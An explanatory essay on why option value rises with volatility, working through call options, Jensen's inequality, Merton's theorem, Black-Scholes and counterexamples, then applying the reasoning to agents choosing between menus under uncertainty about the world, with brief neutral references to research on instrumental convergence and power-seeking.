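# Why option value rises with uncertainty, and whether uncertainty about goals works like volatility

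## Options, volatility and flexible power

An option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. In finance, it is a contract that lets its holder buy or sell an asset, such as a share in a company, at a fixed price. Most investments lose some of their appeal when the future becomes harder to predict, but an option becomes more valuable when the price of its asset swings more widely. The holder of an option to buy, for example, gains from a large rise in the price but can decline to buy after a large fall.

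Philosophers, career advisers and AI researchers have applied this reasoning to agents, meaning anything that chooses between actions to pursue goals, such as a person, a company or perhaps a machine. They hold that the less an agent knows about its world or its own future goals, the more flexible power is worth to it. Flexible power is a position that keeps many actions open, so the agent could pursue many different goals. Money in the bank is the standard example. Whether the reasoning holds for agents depends on why it works for contracts.

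### A call option in numbers

The simplest option is a call, which is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a set day, called the expiry date. *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (Black and Scholes, 1973), which introduced finance's best-known pricing formula, used these terms, and traders still use them.

Suppose that a share costs 100 today and that a call gives its holder the right to buy the share for 100 in a year, when it will be worth either 110 or 90 with equal chances. At 110, the holder pays 100 for something worth 110 and is 10 better off. At 90, nobody would pay 100 for the share, so the holder lets the option lapse and gets nothing. The option's payoffs are therefore 10 and 0, where a payoff is what a position is worth once the holder knows the uncertain quantity. If S is the asset's price at expiry and X is the strike, the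 payoff of a call is S − X or 0, whichever is greater.

The expected value of a position is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For this call it is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A buyer who has signed a binding agreement to buy the same share for 100 on the same day either gains 10 or loses 10, so the expected value is 0. The share and the odds are the same in both cases, so the difference of 5 comes entirely from the right to refuse.

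That right costs money. *An Introduction to Options*, an investor bulletin from the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, works through a call with a strike of $70 and a price, or premium, of $2.20 per share. One contract covers 100 shares, so the buyer pays $220 up front. The share has to reach $72.20 for the buyer to break even. If it is at $65 on the expiry date, the buyer loses only the $220. Sellers of some kinds of option, by contrast, are exposed to unlimited losses.

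Volatility is the standard deviation of an asset's returns over a stated period, where a return is the gain or loss as a fraction of the starting price. In the example the return is either +10% or −10% and the average is zero, so the volatility over the year is 10%. Outcomes near the average lower the volatility. Luehrman (1998), in *Investment Opportunities as Real Options*, pictures an urn of possible future values in which $100 is twice as common as $75 or $125. If the asset is worth $100 today, its volatility is about 18%, although the extreme returns are 25% in each direction. Variance, the square of the volatility, grows in proportion to the number of periods, so a volatility of 20% over one year becomes 40% over four.

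The SEC bulletin lists volatility as one of three things that set an option's premium, along with the time left to expiry and the share price relative to the strike. According to The Economist's *The jumpier prices are, the more valuable is a right to buy*, Fischer Black advised buying options if you think volatility will rise and selling them if you think it will fall.

### From a contract to a menu

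Business schools were the first to apply the idea of an option beyond the options exchange. Luehrman points out that a company with an investment opportunity has the right, but not the obligation, to acquire something, such as the operating assets of a new business. The value of those assets corresponds to the share price, and the amount the company must spend to acquire them corresponds to the strike price. If the company must decide today, the option adds nothing, because the company simply invests if the assets are worth more than they cost. The option matters when the company can wait, because it can still buy the assets if they rise in value and avoid a poor investment if they fall.

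Economists call this the real options approach, and its uses extend far beyond corporate budgeting. In *The Option Value of Life*, Burri (2019) uses it to argue that staying alive often has a positive option value for a person facing an uncertain future.

Applying the idea to agents in general requires a measure of value other than money. Decision theorists use a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average of those numbers. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a scale from 0 to 1, but the choice of scale doesn't affect what the agent does.

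It also requires the idea of a menu, the set of actions or outcomes from which an agent will choose later. An agent makes a commitment when it gives up a menu for one action, or for a smaller menu, before the uncertainty resolves.

Take a nurse with a job offer in another city. Staying in her present job has a utility of 100 for her. Moving would be worth 110 if the city suits her family and 90 if it does not, and she considers the two equally likely. If she had to commit herself today, either choice would have an expected utility of 100. But suppose that she can visit the city first. She will then move if it suits the family and stay if it does not, which gives her 110 or 100, an average of 105. Her menu is worth 5 more than either commitment. That difference is the flexibility premium: the expected value of a menu minus the expected value of the commitment or smaller menu with which one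 compares it. (In the options market a premium is what the buyer pays. Here it is what the agent gains, before subtracting any cost of keeping the menu open.)

The 5 is the same 5 as in the call option, and this is no accident. Write V for the value of moving and K for the value of staying. The nurse will get whichever is greater, and

max(V, K) = K + max(V − K, 0).

The last term is the payoff of a call option on V with strike K, so any menu of two actions is worth its fallback plus a call option on the alternative. The table below shows the parallel, with Luehrman's business version in the middle column.

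| Call option | Company that may invest | Agent with a menu |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the asset | Value of the assets to acquire | Value of an action |
| Strike | Expenditure required | Value of the next best action |
| Expiry | Last date for a decision | Moment of choice |
| Volatility | Riskiness of the assets | Spread of values the agent may face |

The analogy is imperfect because a contract fixes an option's strike price, whereas the value of the next best action may be uncertain. For example, the nurse's current hospital might close a ward. Her menu then resembles a right to swap one risky asset for another, and its value depends on the spread of the difference between them.

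The parallel does not extend to the pricing formula either. Black and Scholes derived the formula by showing how a trader could combine shares and options into a risk-free position, and nobody can do that with a career or a civilization. *[Link] The option value of civilization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection to an essay that treats the future of humanity as a call option, and recommends plain expected utility calculations instead. The comparison between options and menus is therefore about expected payoffs.

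### Flexible power and three kinds of uncertainty

Power can be described as having more options. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) understand power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They observe that money is useful for many ends, while a physically restrained person can pursue very few. Tarsney has a similar idea, that an agent with more power can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities over outcomes, and he makes it precise in several ways.

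Both works belong to a debate about instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as power, are useful for most final goals. An agent may not pursue a means just because it is useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) grants that money helps with many goals, but challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that artificial agents will seek power over people.

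The claim that uncertainty makes power more useful goes further than the claim that power is useful. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes a version of it for humanity as a whole, arguing that if we are profoundly uncertain about our ultimate aims, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise what is valuable and to steer the future towards it. Marginal Revolution's *The option value of civilization* (2019), the essay that the forum post criticises, explicitly mentions volatility. It compares the moral worth of the universe to the payout of a call option and distinguishes the value of the present from the value of the option, which also depends on the volatility of history. *Optionality preservation*, a LessWrong post, extends the claim to any sufficiently advanced intelligence under deep uncertainty about "its own future needs,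 capabilities, and environment".

That last phrase covers different things that need to be separated. A woman might keep her savings in the bank instead of buying a house in the town where she works because she does not know whether her employer will stay there. This is uncertainty about the world. She knows what she wants from a house, but not how well this one would provide it.

Alternatively, she may know all she needs to know about the employer and the town, and still not know whether in five years she will want a garden near her parents or a flat in the capital. This is goal uncertainty, meaning an agent's uncertainty about which goals it will have, or should have, when it chooses. The standard treatment in economics is *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979). Kreps studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later, and who consider a menu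 at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. He showed that, under certain conditions, such people choose menus as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

Finally, someone else can be uncertain about the woman's goals even when she is not. The clerk at her bank has no idea what the money is for, but the woman knows it is for sailing round the world, which she has wanted to do since she was twelve.

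An observer's uncertainty about an agent's goals is easy to mistake for the agent's own, because the mathematics looks alike. Tarsney considers goals drawn at random from a probability distribution, as do Turner and colleagues. In Tarsney's model, the random draw represents our ignorance about the agents, who are certain that their utilities will not change. Turner and colleagues also use the distribution to represent "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", which is the numerical score that the agent maximizes.

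Practical advice tends to blend the agent's two uncertainties as well. 80,000 Hours' *How important is keeping your options open?*, written for people choosing a career, gives several reasons to expect a change of direction: the world can change, and so can one's evidence about which cause is most effective and one's beliefs about what is valuable. The article combines these into a single case for flexibility. They may well all favor flexibility, but an argument that works for one does not automatically work for the others.

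### The conditions to test

The holder of an ordinary call option can take for granted four features that an agent with a menu cannot. For each feature, we therefore need to ask whether it holds when the uncertainty is about the world, the agent's own goals, or someone else's goals.

1. Is the payoff convex? A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points, and concave if the reverse holds. The call in the example pays 0 at a price of 90 and 10 at a price of 110. The straight line between those points passes through 5 at a price of 100, where the call itself pays 0, so its graph sags below the line. This sag is the source of the gain from volatility, by way of a theorem called Jensen's inequality. For an agent, one has to ask how the value of its position varies with whatever it is uncertain about, and whether that graph sags, runs straight or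 bulges upwards.

2. Does the uncertainty resolve before the choice? The holder of a call looks at the share price and then decides. The nurse's menu was worth 105 only because she could visit the city before giving her answer. *Option value*, an introductory guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, accordingly lists the ability to gain information over time and the ability to delay a decision alongside uncertainty itself. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of flexibility to the amount of information that an agent expects to receive, which is a different quantity from the amount that it does not know.

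3. Does the later chooser share the present agent's standard? An investor who buys a call in January wants more money rather than less, and still does in December. A person's values can shift in the meantime, for better or worse by their present lights. Bostrom sees the difficulty. Among the things humanity should aim for, next to more knowledge and more resources, he includes values and preferences that are "not corrupted in the process of getting there".

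4. Can the agent refuse the losses? The holder of a call can lose the premium and no more. Agents may also face downside exposure, that is, losses that fall on them whatever they later choose. The forum post on the option value of civilization accepts that volatility can be worth having, but only in proportion to the power of future generations to stop bad outcomes closer to the time. The same question arises on a smaller scale for the woman with her savings in the bank. She can turn down any house she does not like, but if inflation eats into the money, no later choice of house will give it back.

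## Why a wider spread of prices makes an option worth more

By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average input. A call's payoff is a convex function of the underlying asset's price, which is why volatility makes the call more valuable.

For two outcomes the proof is short. Let the price of an asset be a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p, so that its average is pa + (1 − p)b. Take a convex function f and draw the straight line that joins its graph at a to its graph at b. At the average price, the height of this line is pf(a) + (1 − p)f(b), which is the average of the function. The height of the graph at the same price is f(pa + (1 − p)b), the function of the average. A convex graph never rises above such a line, so

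pf(a) + (1 − p)f(b) ≥ f(pa + (1 − p)b).

With three or more outcomes, we can replace any two by their average and repeat until a single outcome remains. Each replacement lowers the average of the function or leaves it unchanged.

A call with strike K pays max(S − K, 0) when the price ends at S. The graph of this payoff is flat up to K and then climbs at 45 degrees. It bends only upwards, so it is convex.

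The call with a strike of 100 was worth 5 when the asset would end at 90 or 110 with equal chances. If the asset is certain to be worth 100, the same call pays nothing. If it will be worth 70 or 130 with equal chances, the call pays 0 or 30, an average of 15. The average price is 100 in all three cases, so a binding agreement to buy at 100 is still worth 0. Widening the spread from 90 or 110 to 70 or 130 adds 20 to the gain when the price rises, both for the holder of the call and for the buyer bound by the agreement. When the price falls, the bound buyer loses 20 more, but the holder of the call still loses nothing.

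In the example, the wider spread makes the option worth more only because it increases the amount by which the share price can exceed the strike. The probability of exceeding the strike is one half at both spreads. The usual explanation, which Rasmusen (2007) quotes from a finance textbook in *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?*, instead attributes the gain to an increase in that probability.

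### Mean-preserving spreads and Merton's theorem

Jensen's inequality compares an uncertain price with a certain one. To compare two uncertain prices, we need to define "more spread out". Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, examined four definitions and proved that three are equivalent: adding noise to a price, moving probability from the centre to both tails without changing the average, and making the prospect worse for every risk-averse investor. The fourth, higher variance, ranks prices differently.

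The definition of a wider spread in terms of tails is the easiest to use. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from one value to a lower value and a higher one, in proportions that leave the average unchanged. One price distribution is wider than another if a series of such moves can turn the second into the first.

Prices of 90 or 110 can be spread to 70 or 130 in two steps. The first step moves the probability of 1/2 on 90 to the outer prices, with 1/3 going to 70 and 1/6 to 130. Weighted this way, 70 and 130 average 90, so the overall average stays at 100. The call is now worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/6 × 30 = 10. The second step moves the 1/2 on 110, with 1/6 going to 70 and 1/3 to 130. Both prices now have a probability of 1/2, and the call is worth 15. These steps fit Rothschild and Stiglitz's description of noise, in which a lottery winner may receive, instead of a prize, another lottery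 ticket with an expected value equal to that prize.

Robert Merton proved in *Theory of rational option pricing* (1973) that a wider spread never lowers the value of a call. The proof applies Jensen's inequality to the probability that moves. Suppose that a spread takes probability q away from a price y₂. It gives a fraction w of this to a lower price y₁ and the rest to a higher price y₃, where wy₁ + (1 − w)y₃ = y₂. If c is the payoff of the call, the average payoff changes by

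q × [wc(y₁) + (1 − w)c(y₃) − c(y₂)].

The first two terms in the brackets are the average of a convex function over two outcomes, and the third is the function of their average. By Jensen's inequality, the total cannot be negative. A series of spreads is a series of such changes, none of which lowers the value. The same proof works for a put, the right to sell at the strike, because its payoff is also convex. (The party that sold the option has the mirror image of the holder's payoff, which is concave.)

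Rasmusen proves the theorem by considering each possible position of the strike. If the strike is at or below y₁, the holder buys at all three prices, just like someone with a binding agreement, and the spread adds nothing. The spread also adds nothing if the strike is at or above y₃, because the holder gains nothing at any of the three prices. If the strike lies between y₁ and y₃, the holder buys at the top price and refuses at the bottom one, and the spread strictly increases the call's value.

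The theorem also has a converse. If a wider spread of prices can never reduce the value of a position, its payoff must be convex. Rothschild and Stiglitz showed that a function is concave exactly when no increase in risk raises its average, so a payoff is convex exactly when no increase in risk lowers its average. To see why, suppose that a payoff is not convex. Then its graph rises above the line between two of its points at some price in between. If an asset is certain to have that price, spreading the probability to the two end points without changing the average price lowers the average payoff.

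### How much volatility is worth

Merton's theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. Calculating the size requires assuming a probability distribution for the price. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this approach goes back to Louis Bachelier, who used it in 1900.

Start with the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let the price at expiry have mean m and standard deviation s, and let d = (m − K)/s, the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the strike. Write N for the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a certain value, and n for its density, the height of the bell curve. The average payoff of the call is then

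(m − K)N(d) + s n(d).

This follows from writing the price as m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. The holder buys when Z exceeds −d, which has probability N(d), and the payoff is then m − K + sZ. The constant m − K contributes (m − K)N(d) to the expected payoff. The sZ term contributes s n(d), because the integral of z n(z) from −d to infinity is n(d).

This value rises with s at the rate n(d). A larger s stretches the payoffs in the cases where the holder buys, and it also changes which cases those are. The second effect adds nothing to the rate, because the payoff is zero at the boundary between buying and refusing. Since n(d) is always positive, a higher standard deviation makes a call on a normally distributed price worth more, whatever the strike.

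The gain is largest when the mean equals the strike. The call is then worth s n(0), or about 0.40s, which is 4.0 for a standard deviation of 10 and 12.0 for one of 30. The two-outcome example gave higher values, 5 and 15, for the same standard deviations. The difference arises because a call here is worth half the average distance between the price and its mean. That distance is one standard deviation with two equally likely outcomes, but averages about 0.80 of one with a normal distribution.

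When the mean is far below the strike, a call is worth much less than when the two are equal, but its value rises proportionally more as the spread widens. With a mean of 100 and a strike of 120, the call is worth about 0.08 at a standard deviation of 10 and about 1.67 at a standard deviation of 20, almost twenty times as much. When the mean equals the strike, doubling the standard deviation only doubles the value.

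A normal distribution allows negative prices, which is impossible for a share because its owner can lose no more than they paid for it. Black and Scholes instead assumed a log-normal price, one whose logarithm has a normal distribution. If A is the price today, T is the time to expiry in years, r is the interest rate and σ is the annual volatility, their formula for a call is

A N(d₁) − K e^(−rT) N(d₂),

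where d₁ = [ln(A/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

With an asset price and strike of 100, one year to expiry and no interest, this reduces to 100 × [2N(σ/2) − 1]. The table shows the results for a range of volatilities. It also shows the chance that the asset ends the year above 100, and the chance that it ends above 120, if its expected price at expiry is 100.

| Volatility | Value of call with strike 100 | Chance of ending above 100 | Chance of ending above 120 |
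|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.97 | 46% | 16% |
| 40% | 15.85 | 42% | 26% |
| 60% | 23.58 | 38% | 27% |
| 100% | 38.29 | 31% | 25% |
| 200% | 68.27 | 16% | 14% |
| 400% | 95.45 | 2% | 2% |

Doubling the volatility from 20% to 40% almost doubles the value of the call. Quadrupling the time to expiry has the same effect because, with no interest, volatility and time enter the formula only through σ√T. A four-year call at 20% volatility is therefore worth 15.85, the same as a one-year call at 40%.

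The call's value can never exceed 100, the price of the asset. If someone offered you 105 for the call, you could sell it to them, buy the asset for 100 and keep the difference. If they exercised the call, you would hand over the asset and also receive the strike price. Black and Scholes credit Merton with showing that a call's value rises towards this ceiling as the variance grows.

The normal formula has no such ceiling because the price in it can fall indefinitely below zero, so the option can save its holder from unlimited losses. A real share's price can't fall below zero, so the right to refuse to buy at 100 can save at most 100.

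The table also contradicts the textbook explanation that Rasmusen quotes, because as volatility rises, the call becomes more valuable but its holder becomes less likely to use it. The price cannot fall below zero, so keeping the average at 100 requires many low prices to offset a few extremely high ones. At a volatility of 200%, the median price at expiry is about 14.

### Why variance can mislead

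By Merton's theorem, a wider spread of prices cannot lower an option's value, but it may leave the value unchanged. A call with a strike of 140 is worthless if the asset will be worth either 90 or 110, and it is still worthless if the spread widens to 70 or 130. A call with a strike of 60 is worth 40 with either spread, since the holder always buys. The wider spread adds no value to either call because it never changes the holder's decision.

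A higher variance does not guarantee a wider spread either. In a footnote, Rasmusen considers an asset that will be worth 7 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2. He then changes the outcomes to 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.8. The average is 8 in both cases, and the variance rises from 4 to 16. Yet a call with a strike of 11 falls in value from 0.2 to 0, because the asset can no longer be worth more than 11.

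This change is not a mean-preserving spread, since it removes the highest outcome. At a strike of 8, the same change doubles the value of the call, from 0.8 to 1.6. Neither distribution is a wider spread of the other, and which of them makes the better option depends on the strike. (Rasmusen's web page warns that a number of the article's results are false and refers readers to corrections published by Huang and Zhang in 2013. The footnote's arithmetic is easy to check, and the theorem is Merton's.)

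Volatility works as a measure of spread in the Black-Scholes formula because the formula assumes that prices are log-normally distributed. Among log-normal distributions with the same mean, a higher variance always means a wider spread, and the same is true of normal distributions. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that this does not hold for every family of distributions described by two numbers. They construct one in which, with the mean held constant, some risk-averse people would be better off with a higher variance.

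An accurate estimate of the variance may not be enough to value an option. In *Option Pricing When Underlying Stock Returns Are Discontinuous*, Merton (1976) added sudden jumps, such as might follow the discovery of an oil well or the loss of a lawsuit, to the smooth price movements of the Black-Scholes model. All else equal, jumps make an option more valuable. But compared with a smooth price of the same total variance, a price that jumps makes the option worth less when the share price is near the strike, and Merton expected it to make the option worth more when the share price is far from the strike.

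Jensen's inequality is again the reason. The number of jumps is random, so the variance over the option's life is random too, and the option's value is an average of Black-Scholes values over the possible variances. Near the strike, the Black-Scholes value is a concave function of the variance, so this average is lower than the Black-Scholes value at the average variance. Far from the strike, the function is usually convex, so the average is usually higher.

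As a simplified example, suppose the price is equally likely to stay still for a year or to have a volatility of 28.3%. The average variance is the same as with a steady volatility of 20%. A call with a strike of 100 is worth about 5.6, compared with 7.97 at the steady volatility. A call with a strike of 150 is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.19.

Merton also confirmed a conjecture by the economist Paul Samuelson that an option on a share is worth more if the company might suddenly be ruined. Suppose a share costs 100 and is certain to be worth 100 in a year. A call with a strike of 100 is then worthless. If the share instead has a one in ten chance of becoming worthless, it must otherwise be worth about 111 to keep its average at 100, and the average payoff of the call is 0.9 × 11.1, or 10. The call gains value only because the share is worth more when the company survives. If the share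 were still worth 100 in that case, the risk of ruin would lower its average value and add nothing to the call.

### Payoffs that depend on a threshold

Many goals, such as passing an exam or staying solvent, depend on reaching a threshold. Consider a contract that pays 1 if the asset ends above 80 and nothing otherwise. If the asset will be worth either 90 or 110, the contract is certain to pay. If it is equally likely to be worth 70 or 130, the chance of payment falls to 1/2, so the wider spread halves the contract's value.

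Merton's theorem does not apply because the payoff is not convex. The contract pays 1 at a price of 100, but the straight line between its payoffs at 70 and 130 has a height of only 1/2 there. A spread can push the price below the threshold, and the contract pays no extra for a price far above it to offset that loss.

If the threshold is above the average price, some uncertainty helps. With a threshold of 120, widening the possible prices from 90 or 110 to 70 or 130 raises the chance of payment from 0 to 1/2. But in *Volatility can be detrimental to option values!*, Ghoddusi and Fahim (2016) found that the value of a digital option, which pays a fixed amount if the price passes a threshold, can first rise and then fall as volatility increases. For a log-normal price, the chance of passing a threshold above the mean approaches zero as volatility goes to infinity. In the last column of the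 table above, the chance of ending above 120 peaks at a volatility of about 60%.

### When money is worth more in some states

So far we have measured an option's value by its average payoff. Market prices can behave differently, because investors will pay more for money that arrives when they are short of it. Jagannathan (1984), in *Call Options and the Risk of Underlying Securities*, gave a counterexample to Merton's result and attributed the original result to restrictive assumptions about how markets price risky payoffs. Rasmusen explains that an option on a riskier asset may pay most when investors are already wealthy and value extra money less.

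This example uses different numbers from Jagannathan's. The economy will be in a slump or a boom, each with two equally likely outcomes, and the interest rate is zero. Investors will pay 0.375 today for a promise of 1 if a particular slump outcome occurs, but only 0.125 for a promise of 1 if a particular boom outcome occurs.

| Outcome (probability 1/4 each) | Price today of a promise of 1 | Share A | Share B |
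|---|---|---|---|
| Slump, bad news for A | 0.375 | 80 | 100 |
| Slump, good news for A | 0.375 | 120 | 100 |
| Boom, bad news for B | 0.125 | 100 | 70 |
| Boom, good news for B | 0.125 | 100 | 130 |

Both shares cost 100 today and have an average value of 100 at expiry, but B has the wider spread. A call with a strike of 100 pays an average of 5 on A and 7.5 on B, as Merton's theorem would lead us to expect. However, the call on B is worth less today. It pays 30 in a boom, which is worth only 0.125 × 30 = 3.75, whereas the call on A pays 20 in a slump, which is worth 0.375 × 20 = 7.5.

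The prices in the second column add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities, which financial economists call risk-neutral probabilities. Bergman, Grundy and Wiener (1996), in *General Properties of Option Prices*, summarize Jagannathan's condition for restoring the theorem. If two shares have the same price, and one has a wider spread under the risk-neutral probabilities, the option on that share is worth at least as much as the option on the other. Share B doesn't meet this condition, because its extreme values have a combined risk-neutral probability of only 0.25, compared with 0.75 for A. The Black-Scholes model does, because higher volatility widens the risk-neutral distribution too.

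For an agent choosing between menus, the problem disappears if payoffs are measured in utility, since a unit of utility counts equally in every state. But the payoff must then be convex in utility, which is a different requirement from convexity in money.

### When higher volatility fails to widen the spread

Merton's theorem is about the spread of possible prices at expiry. Modern models instead describe how the price moves from moment to moment, and raising the volatility in these models does not always widen the spread at expiry.

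Bergman and colleagues proved that raising volatility never lowers the value of a claim with a convex payoff if the price moves continuously and its volatility depends only on the current price and the date. Under those conditions, a trader who knows only that volatility will stay between 20% and 40%, for example, can conclude that the one-year call in the table must be worth between 7.97 and 15.85.

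The ordering also holds in some more complicated models. *Properties of the American price function in the Heston-type models* (2019) proves it for a popular class of models in which volatility is random, if the payoff is convex and sufficiently smooth. *Properties of option prices in models with jumps* proves a similar result for jumps, under conditions that keep the option's value convex in the asset price. Under those conditions, adding jumps to the same smooth price movements cannot reduce the option's value below the Black-Scholes price.

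The ordering can fail if the volatility in one period depends on what happened in an earlier one. *Convex order for path-dependent derivatives* (2014) contains a two-period counterexample in which raising the volatility of the first period lowers the average of a convex payoff.

A simpler case shows how this can happen. An asset's price starts at 100 and then depends on a coin toss. It stays at 100 after heads, and moves up or down by 20 with equal chances after tails. A call with a strike of 110 pays 10 with probability 1/4, so it is worth 2.5. If the toss also moves the price, up 5 for heads and down 5 for tails, the possible final prices are 105, 115 and 75. The average is still 100 and the variance rises from 200 to 225, but the value of the call halves to 1.25.

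The extra movement lowers the price in exactly the cases where a large swing follows, so it reduces the highest possible price from 120 to 115. Rothschild and Stiglitz require noise to average zero for every value of the original price, which they note is a stronger condition than a lack of correlation. The extra movement averages zero overall, but it is always −5 when the original price would have been 120, so it is not noise in their sense.

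In models of financial bubbles, higher volatility can make a claim with a convex payoff worth less. Ekström and Tysk (2009), in *Bubbles, Convexity and the Black–Scholes Equation*, studied a class of models in which the expected future price is lower than today's price, even with no interest or dividends. In one of their examples, the size of the price's random movements is proportional to the square of the price. If the price starts at 1 and the constant of proportionality is 0.5, the expected price after a year is about 0.95. If the constant is 1, it is about 0.68. A claim that simply pays the asset's price therefore loses value as volatility rises, although its payoff is a straight line and thus convex. The increase in volatility is not a mean-preserving spread, because it lowers the average price as well as widening the movements. Ekström and Tysk proved that higher volatility never lowers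 the value of a convex payoff that has an upper limit. This result covers puts, which can never pay more than the strike, but not calls, which have no maximum payoff.

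## Uncertainty about the world

A call option has a convex payoff because the contract lets its holder refuse to buy. An agent choosing from a menu has no such contract, so its payoff is convex only if it can change its action after learning how the world has turned out.

### How adjustment makes a payoff convex

Suppose a firm can sell as much as it likes at the market price p, and producing q units costs q²/2. Its profit is pq − q²/2, which is highest when q = p, so a firm that always chooses the best output earns p²/2. At a steady price of 10, it makes 10 units and earns 50. If the price is instead equally likely to be 5 or 15, the firm makes 5 units and earns 12.5 at the low price, and makes 15 units and earns 112.5 at the high price. Its average profit is 62.5, although the average price is still 10.

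If the firm has to fix its output at 10 before it sees the price, it earns 10p − 50, which is 0 at the low price and 100 at the high one, an average of 50. The whole gain of 12.5 therefore comes from adjusting output. A firm that could adjust only halfway, to 7.5 or 12.5 units, would average about 59.4, keeping three quarters of the gain.

For each quantity a firm could produce, the graph of profit against price is a straight line whose slope is that quantity. A firm that can adjust its output chooses the highest line at the current price, so its profit follows the upper edge of these lines, which can only bend upwards. A call option has the same structure with two lines, a flat one for not buying and a sloping one for buying.

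The economist Walter Oi published this result in 1961. *Uncertainty Increases Profits?*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, explains it with Oi's diagrams and adds that a firm that chooses its output in advance might still do better than under a stable price. The firm in the example cannot, because with output fixed, its profit is a straight-line function of price, so its average profit equals its profit at the average price. *Variability and average profits*, by Friberg and Martensen, extends Oi's result to input prices and to firms with some power over their selling price.

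Richard Hartman and Andrew Abel later applied the same reasoning to investment. Caballero, in *On the Sign of the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, traces their result to the same source. When the price rises, a competitive firm earns more on what it already produces and also expands its output. This expansion makes profit convex in the price. A wider spread of prices therefore raises the expected profit from an extra machine, so the firm buys more machines. Caballero also shows how the effect can weaken or reverse. If a firm's extra output pushes down its own selling price, the firm has less reason to expand when demand is high. If getting rid of machines also costs the firm far more than adding them, greater uncertainty can lead it to invest less.

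Uncertainty may raise the value of new technologies in the same way. Mandler (2017) argues that replacing a technology with a riskier one of the same average productivity raises expected output, because producers will use the new one heavily if it turns out well and switch to other methods if it does not.

### Information that arrives before the choice

Oi's firm gains because it sees the price before it chooses its output. Good's theorem generalizes this point. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of it in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the theorem in an unpublished note, as had Hosiasson in a neglected 1931 article.

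Let U(a) be the utility of action a, which the agent does not yet know. If it chooses now, the best it can expect is the highest value of E[U(a)] on its menu, where E stands for the expected value. If it first makes a free observation with result y, it will choose the action with the highest E[U(a) | y], the expected utility given that result. Good's theorem is that

E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | y] ] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)].

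To prove it, let a\* be the best action to choose now. The agent can still choose a\* after any observation y, so the best action given y is at least as good as a\* given y. This remains true when both sides are averaged over the possible observations. The average for a\* is its original expected utility, which is the right-hand side. The inequality is strict if there is any chance that the observation will make another action better than a\*.

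The proof assumes that making the observation does not itself lower the agent's utility or affect the outcomes of the actions, and that the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz discusses cases where the theorem's assumptions fail.

The theorem is Jensen's inequality again, with a probability in place of a price. If p is the nurse's probability that the new city suits her family, moving has an expected utility of 90 + 20p and staying has 100. Her menu is worth the greater of the two, so its graph is flat until p reaches ½ and then slopes upwards, like the payoff of a call. Visiting the city moves p from ½ to 0 or 1, which makes the menu worth 105 on average. If she cannot visit but has a friend there whose verdict is right three times out of four, p will move to ¼ or ¾, and the menu is worth ½ × 100 + ½ × 105 = 102.5. Salanié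 and Treich (2009) point out in *Option Value and Flexibility* that the value of any menu is convex in the agent's beliefs, because each action's expected utility is a linear function of the probabilities and the agent takes the highest.

If the nurse can neither visit nor ask anyone, p stays at ½ and her menu is worth 100. It would still be worth 100 if the utility of moving were either 50 or 150, or either 0 or 200. When uncertainty will not resolve before the choice, replacing each action's value with its average changes neither the agent's choice nor the worth of its menu, so even large uncertainty of this kind adds nothing to the flexibility premium.

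The averages have to be averages of utility, not of some underlying quantity. If the damage from a flood grows with the square of the river's height, a wider spread of heights raises the expected damage to a house by the river, even if nobody can forecast the floods. This may be a good reason to live elsewhere, but the expected damage rises just as much for an owner who has no choice about where to live. The wider spread changes the average value of one action without making it more valuable to choose later.

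### The spread of future beliefs

Most agents learn something, but not everything, before they choose. For example, an agent might be offered a project whose value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. It can take the project or decline it and get 0. Before choosing, it sees a signal equal to the project's true value plus independent, normally distributed noise.

If the noise has standard deviation t, the agent's best estimate of the value is the signal multiplied by 100/(100 + t²). The agent gives a noisy signal less weight because it may be far from zero by accident. Before the signal arrives, the agent's future estimate is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 100/√(100 + t²). The agent will take the project if the estimate is positive. The right to decline is then worth about 0.40 times the estimate's standard deviation, by the formula for a call on a normally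 distributed price.

| Standard deviation of noise | Standard deviation of the future estimate | Standard deviation still unresolved | Value of the right to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.99 |
| 10 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 2.82 |
| 30 | 3.16 | 9.49 | 1.26 |
| No signal | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The agent starts out equally uncertain in every row, but the value of the right to decline ranges from 0 to 3.99. Volatility therefore corresponds to the spread of beliefs the agent could hold when it decides. For an ordinary call, this spread matches the initial uncertainty about the share price, because the holder sees the price before deciding.

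Even a poor signal can be useful. With a noise of 30, the signal resolves only a tenth of the variance, but the right to decline is still worth almost a third of what it would be with a perfect signal.

This result does not depend on the normal distribution. Salanié and Treich call one signal more precise than another if every decision maker would prefer to see it, or equivalently, if adding noise to it could produce the other signal. The distribution of the agent's future beliefs under the more precise signal is always a mean-preserving spread of the distribution under the less precise one, so Merton's theorem about prices also applies to beliefs.

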